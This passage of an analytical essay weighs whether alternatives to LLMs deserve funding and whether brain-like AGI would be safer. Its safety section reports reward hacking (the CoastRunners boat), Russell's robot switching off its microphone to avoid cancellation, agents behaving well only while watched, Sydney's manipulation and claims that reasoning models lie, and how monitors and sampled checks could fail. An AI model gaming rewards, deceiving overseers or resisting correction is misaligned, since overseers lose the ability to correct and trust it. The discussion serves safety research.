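If everybody picks the more promising method, all 100 work on A, and the hundredth adds only 0.02 percentage points to its chance. Moving that one person to B would add nearly 0.6 points. The best split has about 62 people on A. (Kitcher simplifies by assuming that the two methods can't both work, and his formula then gives 57.)

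Self-interest helps spread researchers across methods. Suppose that everyone on a successful method shares the credit for it equally. With all 100 on A, each can expect 0.6% of a prize, and the first person to move to B can expect 1.5%. People keep moving until they can expect about 0.8% on either method, which happens with about 72 on A. The chance of success is then 67.8%, only 0.4 percentage points below the best possible, so a lopsided field isn't necessarily badly run. With nobody on B, the chance is 8.6 points below the best, and putting ten people on B recovers more than half of that loss.

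The result depends on A being nearly saturated. If both methods needed ten times as many people to make the same progress (n/200 in place of n/20), the best split would put all 100 on A. Much of the disagreement about scaling is about whether deep learning is nearly saturated. Those who think another billion dollars of computation will produce a lot of progress have a good reason to leave other routes alone for now, while those who expect returns to fall off should want to spread the money.

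Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. Suppose the same two methods each go from almost no chance of success to their best chance as their teams grow to 30 people, with most of the gain in the middle. A lone researcher who leaves A can expect only 0.1% of a prize, so nobody leaves, although having 30 people on each method would raise the field's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.72. If eight people moved together, each would do better than by staying, and others would then follow. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can start such a move by taking their staff with them. Yann LeCun and David Silver did roughly this when they left Meta and DeepMind to start companies.

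The model's weakest assumption is that everyone knows the chances. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised it, and Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, proposes picturing research as an unknown landscape that scientists must explore to find out which approaches work. That is closer to the state of AI, where nobody can say whether Monty's ceiling is 30% or 0.3%. The difference matters because, in the invented case, moving somebody to B is worthwhile only if B's ceiling is above about 1%.

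Credit in AI doesn't divide equally either. A paper on a popular method has more potential readers, so researchers can each get more credit when others work on the same method. This may partly explain why *A narrowing of AI research?* found company papers more influential, although they may also have been better or had famous authors. The large laboratories also pay very well for people who can improve LLMs, and they don't cut salaries as they hire more of them. Less popular fields can be harder to enter too. Jensen and colleagues note that neuromorphic computing draws on neuroscience, physics, electrical engineering and more, which can put off people early in their careers. These pressures weaken the incentive to spread out in Kitcher's model, and may well reverse it, but nobody has measured by how much.

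### Forty years out of fashion

Neural networks are the best-known example of a good idea that a field abandoned. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, which learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. According to Transformer, The New York Times expected it to walk, talk and be conscious one day.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't perform some very simple tasks. For example, it can't switch on only when exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1. The unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. A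 second layer solves the problem, but few people then knew a practical way to train one. By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules.

Tools and training then favoured symbolic AI. Students were expected to know LISP or Prolog, two programming languages well suited to logic, and Hooker describes writing neural networks in them as cumbersome. Neural network research survived in universities, mostly on government money. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research also supported a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton, which included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 a network from Hinton's group won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the companies then took up neural networks.

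This shows that most of a field can be wrong about a method for decades, but it is weaker evidence that a large investment would have corrected the mistake sooner. Hooker says that by 1989 researchers had nearly all the necessary algorithms but not the hardware. Several teams built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, and gave up because each new version cost too much and there were too few buyers. A billion dollars in 1985 might have bought many computers that were still too slow. Small grants that kept people and ideas going until GPUs arrived may have been about the right policy, though the funders could hardly have known that.

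It is also unclear how many other ideas the field has neglected. Neural networks are famous because they came back, but people don't write histories of the methods that were unfashionable in 1969 and deserved to stay that way.

### Well-funded projects that fell short

Some rivals of neural networks were well funded. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent roughly $400 million over the following decade on parallel computers for logic programming, hoping to build machines that could reason and converse. The project built working computers, but ordinary ones improved so quickly that they overtook the specialised designs, and the conversing machines were never built. Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand, had steady support for decades and kept to its plan, but the plan didn't work.

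The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who proposed it, had promised to simulate the whole human brain on a computer within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter objecting to the plan, partly because they thought it premature, and the project changed its leadership and turned towards shared tools and data. It produced detailed brain atlases but did not simulate the whole brain.

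It isn't clear that more money would have rescued any of them, since each lacked something that nobody knew how to supply. That is a reason to doubt that a small budget is the main obstacle for a brain-inspired or symbolic route. However, these are three of the most conspicuous failures, and conspicuous projects tend to promise too much. All three also committed large sums to one plan early on, so they are better evidence against that way of funding than against alternatives in general.

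### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the strongest argument for concentrating on one method. Richard Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation have proved the most effective in the end, by a wide margin. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more calculation beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

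Sutton thinks researchers go wrong because they plan for the computers they have. With fixed computing power, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it always helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a system full of hand-built knowledge is often too complicated to make good use of the extra computation. Its progress levels off, and then a simpler method overtakes it. Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, can keep using more computation without limit.

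Sutton's argument supports concentration because people who work on a general method benefit from each other's progress and from cheaper chips. It also counts against several alternatives. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. Monty has three-dimensional space built in, AXIOM has objects, and BIGAI's test assumes a fixed set of values. Monty and AXIOM beat neural networks on small tasks with little data, which is the early advantage Sutton predicts for such systems. Nobody has scaled up either system far enough to see whether the disappointment he predicts later on follows.

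But the Bitter Lesson doesn't specifically favour predicting text. Search counts as much as learning, so a system that found programs by search could qualify if it kept improving with more computation. In a March 2026 lecture, Rogers (2026) quoted Sutton's September 2025 remark that LLMs clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". By Sutton's own reasoning, that could mean LLMs will level off. The scores and proofs of 2026 show no sign of this yet, though much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Sutton recommends. Rogers also asks why, if computation is the answer, developers need ever more data and spend so much effort choosing the right mixture of it.

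Sutton's argument relies on computation getting cheaper, and Hooker points out that it no longer gets cheaper equally for every method. Chip makers used to speed up all programs by fitting more transistors on a chip. As that has slowed, they have turned to chips that mainly speed up matrix multiplication, so a general method that needs some other kind of calculation benefits much less. Hardware can also be built to suit a particular method, which is partly why a chess program beat Kasparov. Sutton's argument therefore doesn't imply that people should back whatever runs fastest on current GPUs.

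### Telling a neglected idea from a poor one

Neglected ideas and poor ones look much alike to outsiders because both have few supporters and unimpressive results. To tell them apart, a funder needs information that advocates rarely publish.

The most important evidence is how quickly a method improves as computation and data grow, measured over at least a few sizes and compared with a standard method tuned with equal care. Given Tay and colleagues' experiment, neither a win nor a loss at a single size should persuade anyone. It would also help if the person tuning the standard method wanted it to win.

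The funder should also ask how many arithmetic operations a method needs, as well as how long it takes. If it needs fewer operations than a transformer but takes longer, the cause may be the chips or the software, and an engineer can estimate what it would cost to fix them. If it needs more operations for the same result, the inefficiency is in the method rather than the hardware. Monty passes this test with 77 objects but might fail it with thousands.

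The value of another grant also depends on what limits the method. Money can pay for larger tests, better software or enough staff to reach a critical mass, but it is less useful when the obstacle is a missing idea, as it is for Monty with language.

Finally, a funder needs to know whether the alternative would fail for the same reasons as the main method. In the invented case of A and B, the two methods' chances of success are independent. If B could work only where A also worked, moving anyone from A to B would lower the overall chance of success. World models and LLMs both rely on gradient descent and the same chips, and both have trouble with continual learning, so some of the same problems could stop both. Active inference or program search might still work if gradient descent turned out to be the problem, which makes them somewhat more valuable to fund than their own chances of success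 suggest.

Most of these answers don't exist yet for the routes outside deep learning. Getting them would take a few years of modest grants and some independent testers, and would cost far less than Japan and the European Union spent before they got their answers.

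## Would the large laboratories find the next method anyway?

Separate funding for alternatives would matter little if the companies that now scale LLMs could switch to a better method whenever they needed one. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that they could. He was answering people who think AGI must be far off because LLMs will never reach it, but his reasoning also applies to the fear that the field is stuck with LLMs.

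Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method. He still expects it to use neural networks, because the human brain is a network of neurons, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as Yann LeCun accept that much and object to LLMs. If only the LLM has to change, a replacement might come within a few years, and the laboratories could train it at full size almost at once. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time was spent scaling up, and the big computers now exist. When scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories test the proposals they "already have lying around", after which progress would continue from where it left off.

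### How soon could a replacement come?

Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Suppose the transformer will be the latest big advance for L years in total, and T of those years have passed. If 2026 is equally likely to fall at any point in that period, the fraction T/L is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Another advance arrives within t years if L is no more than T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The chance of this is

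1 − T/(T + t) = t/(t + T)

The transformer dates from 2017, nine years ago. The chance of another advance within three years is therefore 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, and it reaches 50% after nine years. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI will soon add to it.

The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts. The table applies the formula to landmarks from Alexander's own list.

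| Latest comparable advance | Years by 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: models that reason before answering | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| 2022: chatbots tuned with human feedback | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| 2017: transformer and LLM | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| 2010: modern deep learning | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| 1967: multilayer perceptron | 59 | 5% | 14% |

LeCun and David Silver want to replace the LLM but keep deep learning, so their proposals belong in the 2017 row. Jeff Hawkins wants to do without networks trained by gradient descent, which is a change at least as deep as the one in 1967. By Alexander's own rule, a discovery of that size is unlikely within three years.

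The rule is also hard to prove wrong. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given the same 25% chance of another landmark within three years. The next one on the list took another 34 years, but the rule gave a 21% chance (9/43) of a wait at least that long, so the delay hardly counts against it. A formula that fits a wait of either three years or 34 is a weak guide, and its only input is the age of a single advance. Alexander also chose the landmarks in hindsight, as ancestors of today's LLMs. And the 25% covers any advance as big as the transformer, so the chance of getting the particular one that AGI needs can be no higher.

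The claim about ready computers holds for a new kind of network that runs well on graphics chips, but it is weaker for Monty, whose modules suit those chips poorly, and for a robot that needs months of practice in the physical world.

### The stall of 2024

The laboratories have already faced something like the situation Alexander describes. In late 2024, news reports said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next, larger models. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, described how quickly industry opinion turned from scaling up models to "inference scaling", which means spending more computation while a model answers. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it replies, had just shown that this could work.

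OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in late 2026 that show how much the change achieved. The figures compare models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text before any later training, with an index that combines many benchmark scores. The numbers below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
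|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3 beat it on the index because OpenAI had trained them further with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models.

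This is good evidence for Alexander's view. When one way of using computation gave disappointing results, the laboratories already had another and hardly lost any time. But the new method was similar to the old one. It kept the transformer and pretraining, and added a kind of learning that researchers had studied for decades.

The setback may also have been less serious than it looked. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run that followed the earlier trend would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. Reasoning was a way to improve models with less computation. The laboratories therefore haven't yet faced a situation where no kind of additional computation helps.

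### What they are working on now

The large laboratories don't all assume that scaling is enough. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives about even odds that a big idea or two is still missing, though he also told an interviewer that existing techniques might reach artificial general intelligence "with some innovation". In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper and had helped lead Google's Gemini. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that Shazeer leads OpenAI's research on model architecture. According to 龙玥, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, his job is to explore new designs and keep developing the transformer.

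Google has published work on networks that keep learning while in use. In *Titans*, which came out at the end of 2024, Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni put a small memory network inside a larger model. As the model reads, the memory tries to predict each new item, and its weights M change according to its error ℓ:

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ(M)

M ← (1 − α)M + S

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error, so a surprising item changes the memory more than a predictable one. S carries some of that surprise over to the items that follow, and α makes old contents fade. The model sets η, θ and α as it runs. A 2025 follow-up, *Nested Learning*, updates different parts of a network at different speeds, so some parts adapt quickly while others retain earlier learning.

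These papers try to fix one of the main weaknesses critics see in LLMs, and they come from one of the companies those critics accuse of neglecting it. However, Titans was designed to handle very long texts, which is much easier than learning a job over a year. It also uses gradient descent throughout and, like Shazeer's work, is a search for the next neural network. It gives little reason to think that Google or OpenAI would turn to active inference or program search.

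Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, thinks the balance has already shifted from scaling to research. Transformer quotes him as saying that the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". About a year earlier, he had told Reuters that the age of scaling was the 2010s. Narayanan and colleagues take such changes of story as a reason not to rely on industry leaders' forecasts, since their interests influence what they say. Sutskever's new company would benefit if ideas mattered more than size.

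### Progress that doesn't come from size

The best evidence that ideas already matter comes from the companies' own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, under a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed if OpenAI had kept increasing training computation at its old pace. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

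Outsiders have tried to measure the same thing. Epoch AI combines benchmark scores with estimates of the computation behind each model to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra computation and how much from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) uses this approach and estimates that software efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a model of a given ability would need about a sixth of the computation a year later.

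AI systems now do part of this research. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and took some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise from under 1% in February is more informative than the exact level.

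METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain.

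Readers have to take much of this on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Would automated researchers look far enough afield?

If AI can do research, the laboratories might explore many more ideas than people have time for, but there is little evidence on whether they would explore unfamiliar ones.

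*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On each of eight AI research problems, a model decided what to try, and a coding agent that was the same in every run carried out the experiments on a single graphics chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same limits, and models were compared with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

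Models' efficiency on this test has doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of speeding up. Models have therefore improved faster at reaching a good result with little computing than at finding a better one.

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but TasteVal measures only the last two. They chose the problems themselves and made sure the answers were quick to check. A researcher looking for a new route to AGI has to choose the problem and can't check the answer quickly. Khurram Javed expects his continual learning methods to do worse than existing ones at first, so an automated researcher that looked for the quickest gain in a score would probably drop them.

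Other tests of judgment tend to reward agreement with people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other people and 50% for guessing. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Neither test could detect a good idea that the people involved would have rejected, as most experts in 1971 would have rejected neural networks.

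For now, people also set the automated researchers to work on deep learning. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. OpenAI also describes using an AI researcher to improve deep learning rather than replace it. It hopes to have one by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

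On the other hand, Claude's surprising steps in the Riemann proof show that a model can find approaches that aren't obvious when a checker can verify its work. An AI system doing research also has no career to protect, so it wouldn't avoid an unpopular idea, as people do, for fear of spending ten years on it. Because such systems cost a thirtieth as much as an expert, a company could afford to have a few hundred of them work on ideas that are unlikely to succeed. Small groups could do the same with public models, though with far less computing power and without the stronger models that laboratories keep for themselves. At present, the choices of the people in charge seem to be the main limit on the search for new methods.

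### Who leaves the ideas lying around?

Jerry Tworek says he left OpenAI, and LeCun says he left Meta, because of choices like these. Tworek still thinks current designs can improve, according to The Decoder, and Observer reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at first supported LeCun's project. Both men had new companies to promote, but Alexander himself writes that the leading laboratories "won't risk pursuing" new paradigms while LLMs keep improving.

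A researcher with an odd idea may not get to use a large laboratory's computers, even if it has plenty. Hindustan Times cites former Google employees who say that researchers at the company must navigate internal politics to get computing power.

Secrecy could also make it harder for anyone else to build on what a laboratory finds. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then much smaller, turned it into ChatGPT. Companies now publish much less. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share even their pretraining loss, and McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Keeping a method secret for long is difficult, though. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model about four months after o1 first appeared.

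The more serious gap in Alexander's argument is the supply of ideas. If the laboratories won't pursue new paradigms until they need one, somebody else has to develop the candidates beforehand. In 2024 they could turn to reinforcement learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed at universities since the 1980s, long before it had any commercial use. Lean and neural networks also spent years with few commercial customers. Nobody has yet developed active inference or Monty far enough for a laboratory to find out within a few months whether it works. Getting them to that point takes small experiments and patient people. If they work, the laboratories have strong reason to pay for the large experiments themselves.

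## Would a different route be safer?

Whoever gets one of the neglected routes working will also influence how easy the first AGI is to control. Some funders, including Astera, count this in favour of alternatives. Astera's *AGI Program* calls some paths to AGI "probably more safe than others" but doesn't promise that the brain-like path is one of them. Astera hopes that learning whether that path is safer or more dangerous would steer the whole field in a better direction.

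Nobody can learn much about how a brain-like AGI behaves without building a good part of one. If it turned out to be dangerous, others would still know how to build it. If it turned out to be safer but less capable than LLMs, companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in LLMs might well keep building them anyway.

### A cortex without the old brain

Jeff Hawkins thinks his route is safer. He debated this with the writer Sam Harris in "The Future of Intelligence", a 2021 episode of Harris's podcast. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, an account of the debate, Hawkins accepted that intelligent machines carry risks but not that they could wipe out humanity. In his view, engineers would copy only the neocortex, the part of the brain that Monty imitates, and leave out the older parts, which supply hunger, fear and the urge to survive. His book *A Thousand Brains* compares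 the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a place but has no wish to go there. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun co-wrote for Scientific American, similarly argues that AI never had to evolve and so has no instinct to dominate.

Both men are probably right that a machine wouldn't want power just because animals do. But few people want a machine that only models the world. The Thousand Brains Project expects robotics to be Monty's most natural use, and a robot needs something to decide where to go. Hawkins accepts this, and notes that construction robots on Mars would otherwise sit idle.

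A machine with a goal can develop something like a survival instinct by reasoning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off. If the robot ranks its plans only by the chance that the coffee arrives, and expects a 10% chance that somebody will cancel the order on the way, it will switch off its own microphone, because that raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%. Engineers could cause this behavior just by leaving the possibility of cancellation out of the first order, although Hawkins says they would have to go out of their way to build a machine that obeys one order and ignores the next.

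Monty is no threat because it does little more than choose where to point a sensor. Hawkins's argument fails for the more capable machine he hopes Monty will become.

### Rules the planner can't change

LeCun says that LLMs are hard to control because training only makes good behaviour more likely. He also told an audience at Brown in April 2026 that acting without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous", as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports. His alternative adds safety rules to the kind of planner that V-JEPA 2 uses. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes a machine that searches for the actions with the lowest total cost:

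total cost = C(s_T) + Σ G(s_t)

Here s_t is the state the world model predicts at step t, C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G is a "guardrail" that adds a penalty for every dangerous state along the way. The guardrail is fixed, so learning can't weaken it.

In an invented example, a robot is carrying a hot pan to a table. The direct route reaches the table but passes 20 cm from a child. A detour would leave the robot a metre short when the plan ends. If G adds a penalty of 100 whenever the pan comes within half a metre of a person, the direct route totals 100 (0 for distance left plus the penalty) and the detour totals 1 (one metre left and no penalty). The robot takes the detour because its total is lower, then plans again and reaches the table. It needs no training on pans and children, and an engineer can read the rule and change the penalty.

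This works well in a factory, where the hazards are few and sensors can measure them. It is much harder in the open world. The guardrail can penalise only what the world model represents, and a JEPA encoder may leave out details that are hard to predict, including ones a safety rule needs.

Searching also makes the guardrail's mistakes more likely to matter. LeCun argues that LLMs are doomed because errors accumulate. If each word has a probability e of going wrong, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37% for e = 1% and n = 100. The same arithmetic applies to his planner. Suppose its search finds 100 dangerous shortcuts, the guardrail misses 1% of dangers, and any shortcut whose danger it misses scores better than every safe plan. The chance that the guardrail catches all 100 is again 37%, and if it misses any, the planner will pick a dangerous one. Both calculations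 are too pessimistic, since errors aren't independent, an LLM can go back and correct itself, and a robot that replans after every step may notice the child in time. LeCun applies this reasoning only to LLMs, though its flaws are the same in both cases.

The largest gap is in what the fixed rules should be. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, examined LeCun's 2022 proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's design has an unchangeable module that works like innate drives. It might make the machine dislike a low battery, enjoy novelty and take pleasure in the joy of people nearby. Byrnes points out that a machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to take control of its own power supply. The proposal describes the kinder drives in only a few phrases, so he had to guess how an engineer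 would build them. One way is to pay people to rate video clips for joy, praise and pain, train a network on the ratings, and then freeze the network. A robot could then score highly by keeping people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking it.

That scenario depends on Byrnes's guess, and LeCun might have something better in mind. But in his 2022 proposal, neither learning nor outside changes can alter the module, so any mistake in it would be permanent. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the task to making aircraft safe, but aircraft engineers have a clear definition of failure and a century of crashes to study. V-JEPA 2 doesn't test LeCun's idea either, since its planner scores actions only by their distance from the goal.

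*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that a planner of this kind would be much easier to inspect, provided that people can understand its model's hidden states, because it plans explicitly with a model that only makes predictions. Systems such as AXIOM should be easier still, since their rules are readable from the start. Being able to read a machine's goals is valuable, but people still have to know what goals it should have.

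### The boat that never finished the race

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Although it crashed into other boats and caught fire, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

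Circling was the right answer to the problem the researchers had set the agent, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a full course takes 60 seconds and earns 400 points, and each four-second circle in the lagoon earns 30. After 60 seconds the circling boat has 450 points and can keep scoring. If the researchers added 1,000 points for finishing, circling would still win in any game longer than about 187 seconds, because at 7.5 points a second it would have passed 1,400. Any fixed bonus leaves a similar loophole, which somebody has to find.

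With agents like this one, programmers can watch what happens, stop the agent, change the reward and try again. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes expects that to work until an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction. It would then treat the correction as an obstacle and behave well until nobody could stop it.

In the essay, Byrnes responds to Silver and Sutton's plan to build rewards from signals such as step counts and adjust them to the user's feedback. He points out that an agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. The user would complain, but Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that a reward based on people's reactions can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught". A capable agent might learn either, and he expects it to learn the second.

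He also thinks that living among people wouldn't make such an agent kind. In his example, an agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if it already wants some. It doesn't learn to want to do what the man does. Most people do pick up some of that desire, because they have an innate wish to fit in and be liked. Byrnes thinks these social drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and amount to perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, though nobody knows what that code is.

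If he is right, Hawkins's plan looks worse, because leaving out the old brain would remove compassion along with fear.

None of this has been tested on a brain-like AGI, since none exists. Byrnes calls it "all but certain" that a friendly-seeming one would be faking, which is far more confidence than an untested theory justifies. A reader's comment on his reply to Silver and Sutton suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before agents become extremely capable. That is plausible for obvious failures, such as a boat that goes in circles, because nobody would pay for the product, but it is less reassuring for an agent that does its job well only while people are watching.

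Byrnes sees some hope because evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, through innate drives, whereas programmers would write the drives themselves, and the existence of kind people shows that some set of drives can work. This is also the best safety argument for funding neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* adds that brains cope with tiny changes to an image that make a neural network mistake a chihuahua for a microwave, and that people usually grasp what an instruction means. It also says that scientists don't understand the relevant mechanisms well.

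### What human text supplies

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, told Transformer that the field may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models before agents that learn everything from reward. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing takes on something like the average of the values in it. Those values are ordinary enough that developers can adjust them towards honesty and helpfulness. He warned that an approach based more on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous".

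A language model asked to win the boat race would have started from human behaviour, and the text it was trained on would have shown that races have a finishing line. It might still have circled if further training had rewarded that strongly enough. The CoastRunners agent started from random moves, and the score was its only information about the purpose of the race.

Byrnes attributes the difference to how the two systems learn. For a language model, predicting the next word and writing it are the same operation, so it acquires people's habits directly from their text. Watching people only makes an agent better at predicting them. The same applies to JEPA. A million hours of video may teach V-JEPA 2 what people do with cups, but its planner uses that knowledge for whatever goal it is given.

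To illustrate how much pretraining contributes, he guesses that a network with random weights might produce a hard proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, and a model that has also had reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises, or 95%. That is a little less than the 99% he claims, but it is still most of the improvement. He also warned that the balance would change as developers used more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards success however it is achieved.

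Training a model on human text does not guarantee good behaviour. In 2023 the Bing search engine's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a journalist that it wanted to hack computers and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The Transmitter suggests that it may have been copying hostile exchanges in its training text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes also cites reports from heavy users that the reasoning models of 2025 lied and cheated much more than the previous generation.

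Those reports are anecdotal, but they fit Byrnes's warning about reinforcement learning. If he is right, Marblestone's argument is strongest for the chatbots of a few years ago, and every increase in reinforcement learning weakens it. It still counts against David Silver's plan to start with no human data, but less against Khurram Javed's version of continual learning, which allows any amount of pretraining. Such an agent would begin with roughly human habits, but it is unclear how many it would keep after a year of learning from rewards.

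### Safety research has its own monoculture

Byrnes estimates that over 90% of AGI safety researchers study LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. These are his impressions, and he works in the neglected area himself, but few people would dispute that the field focuses mostly on LLMs.

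Several of the field's methods would transfer badly. Testers examine a model before release, assuming that customers will get the same model. That is roughly true while its weights stay fixed, but an agent that learns on the job keeps changing after the test. Monitors read an LLM's written reasoning, whereas a JEPA planner's intermediate steps are lists of numbers. Many researchers hope that weaker, trusted models can check samples of a stronger model's work. But Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months building up a company. A checker sampling one decision in a thousand couldn't judge that decision without learning most of what the AI had learned.

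Regulators could also miss a method that needs little compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If Oak Lab ever gets an agent to learn on 20 watts, the agent's training may never come near that threshold, and far more people could afford to copy it.

The usual reply is that an early start lets safety researchers study a system while it is still weak. Whether that helps depends on how long the weak stage lasts. Suppose that, without extra funding, a new approach would produce its first working system in 2036 and a dangerous one in 2038. If funding moved those dates to 2029 and 2034, the danger would come four years sooner, but researchers would have five years to prepare instead of two. If it moved them to 2029 and 2030, researchers would have only one year. Scott Alexander expects that large laboratories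 could scale up a new method within months. If he is right, the short gap is more likely, whoever develops the method first.

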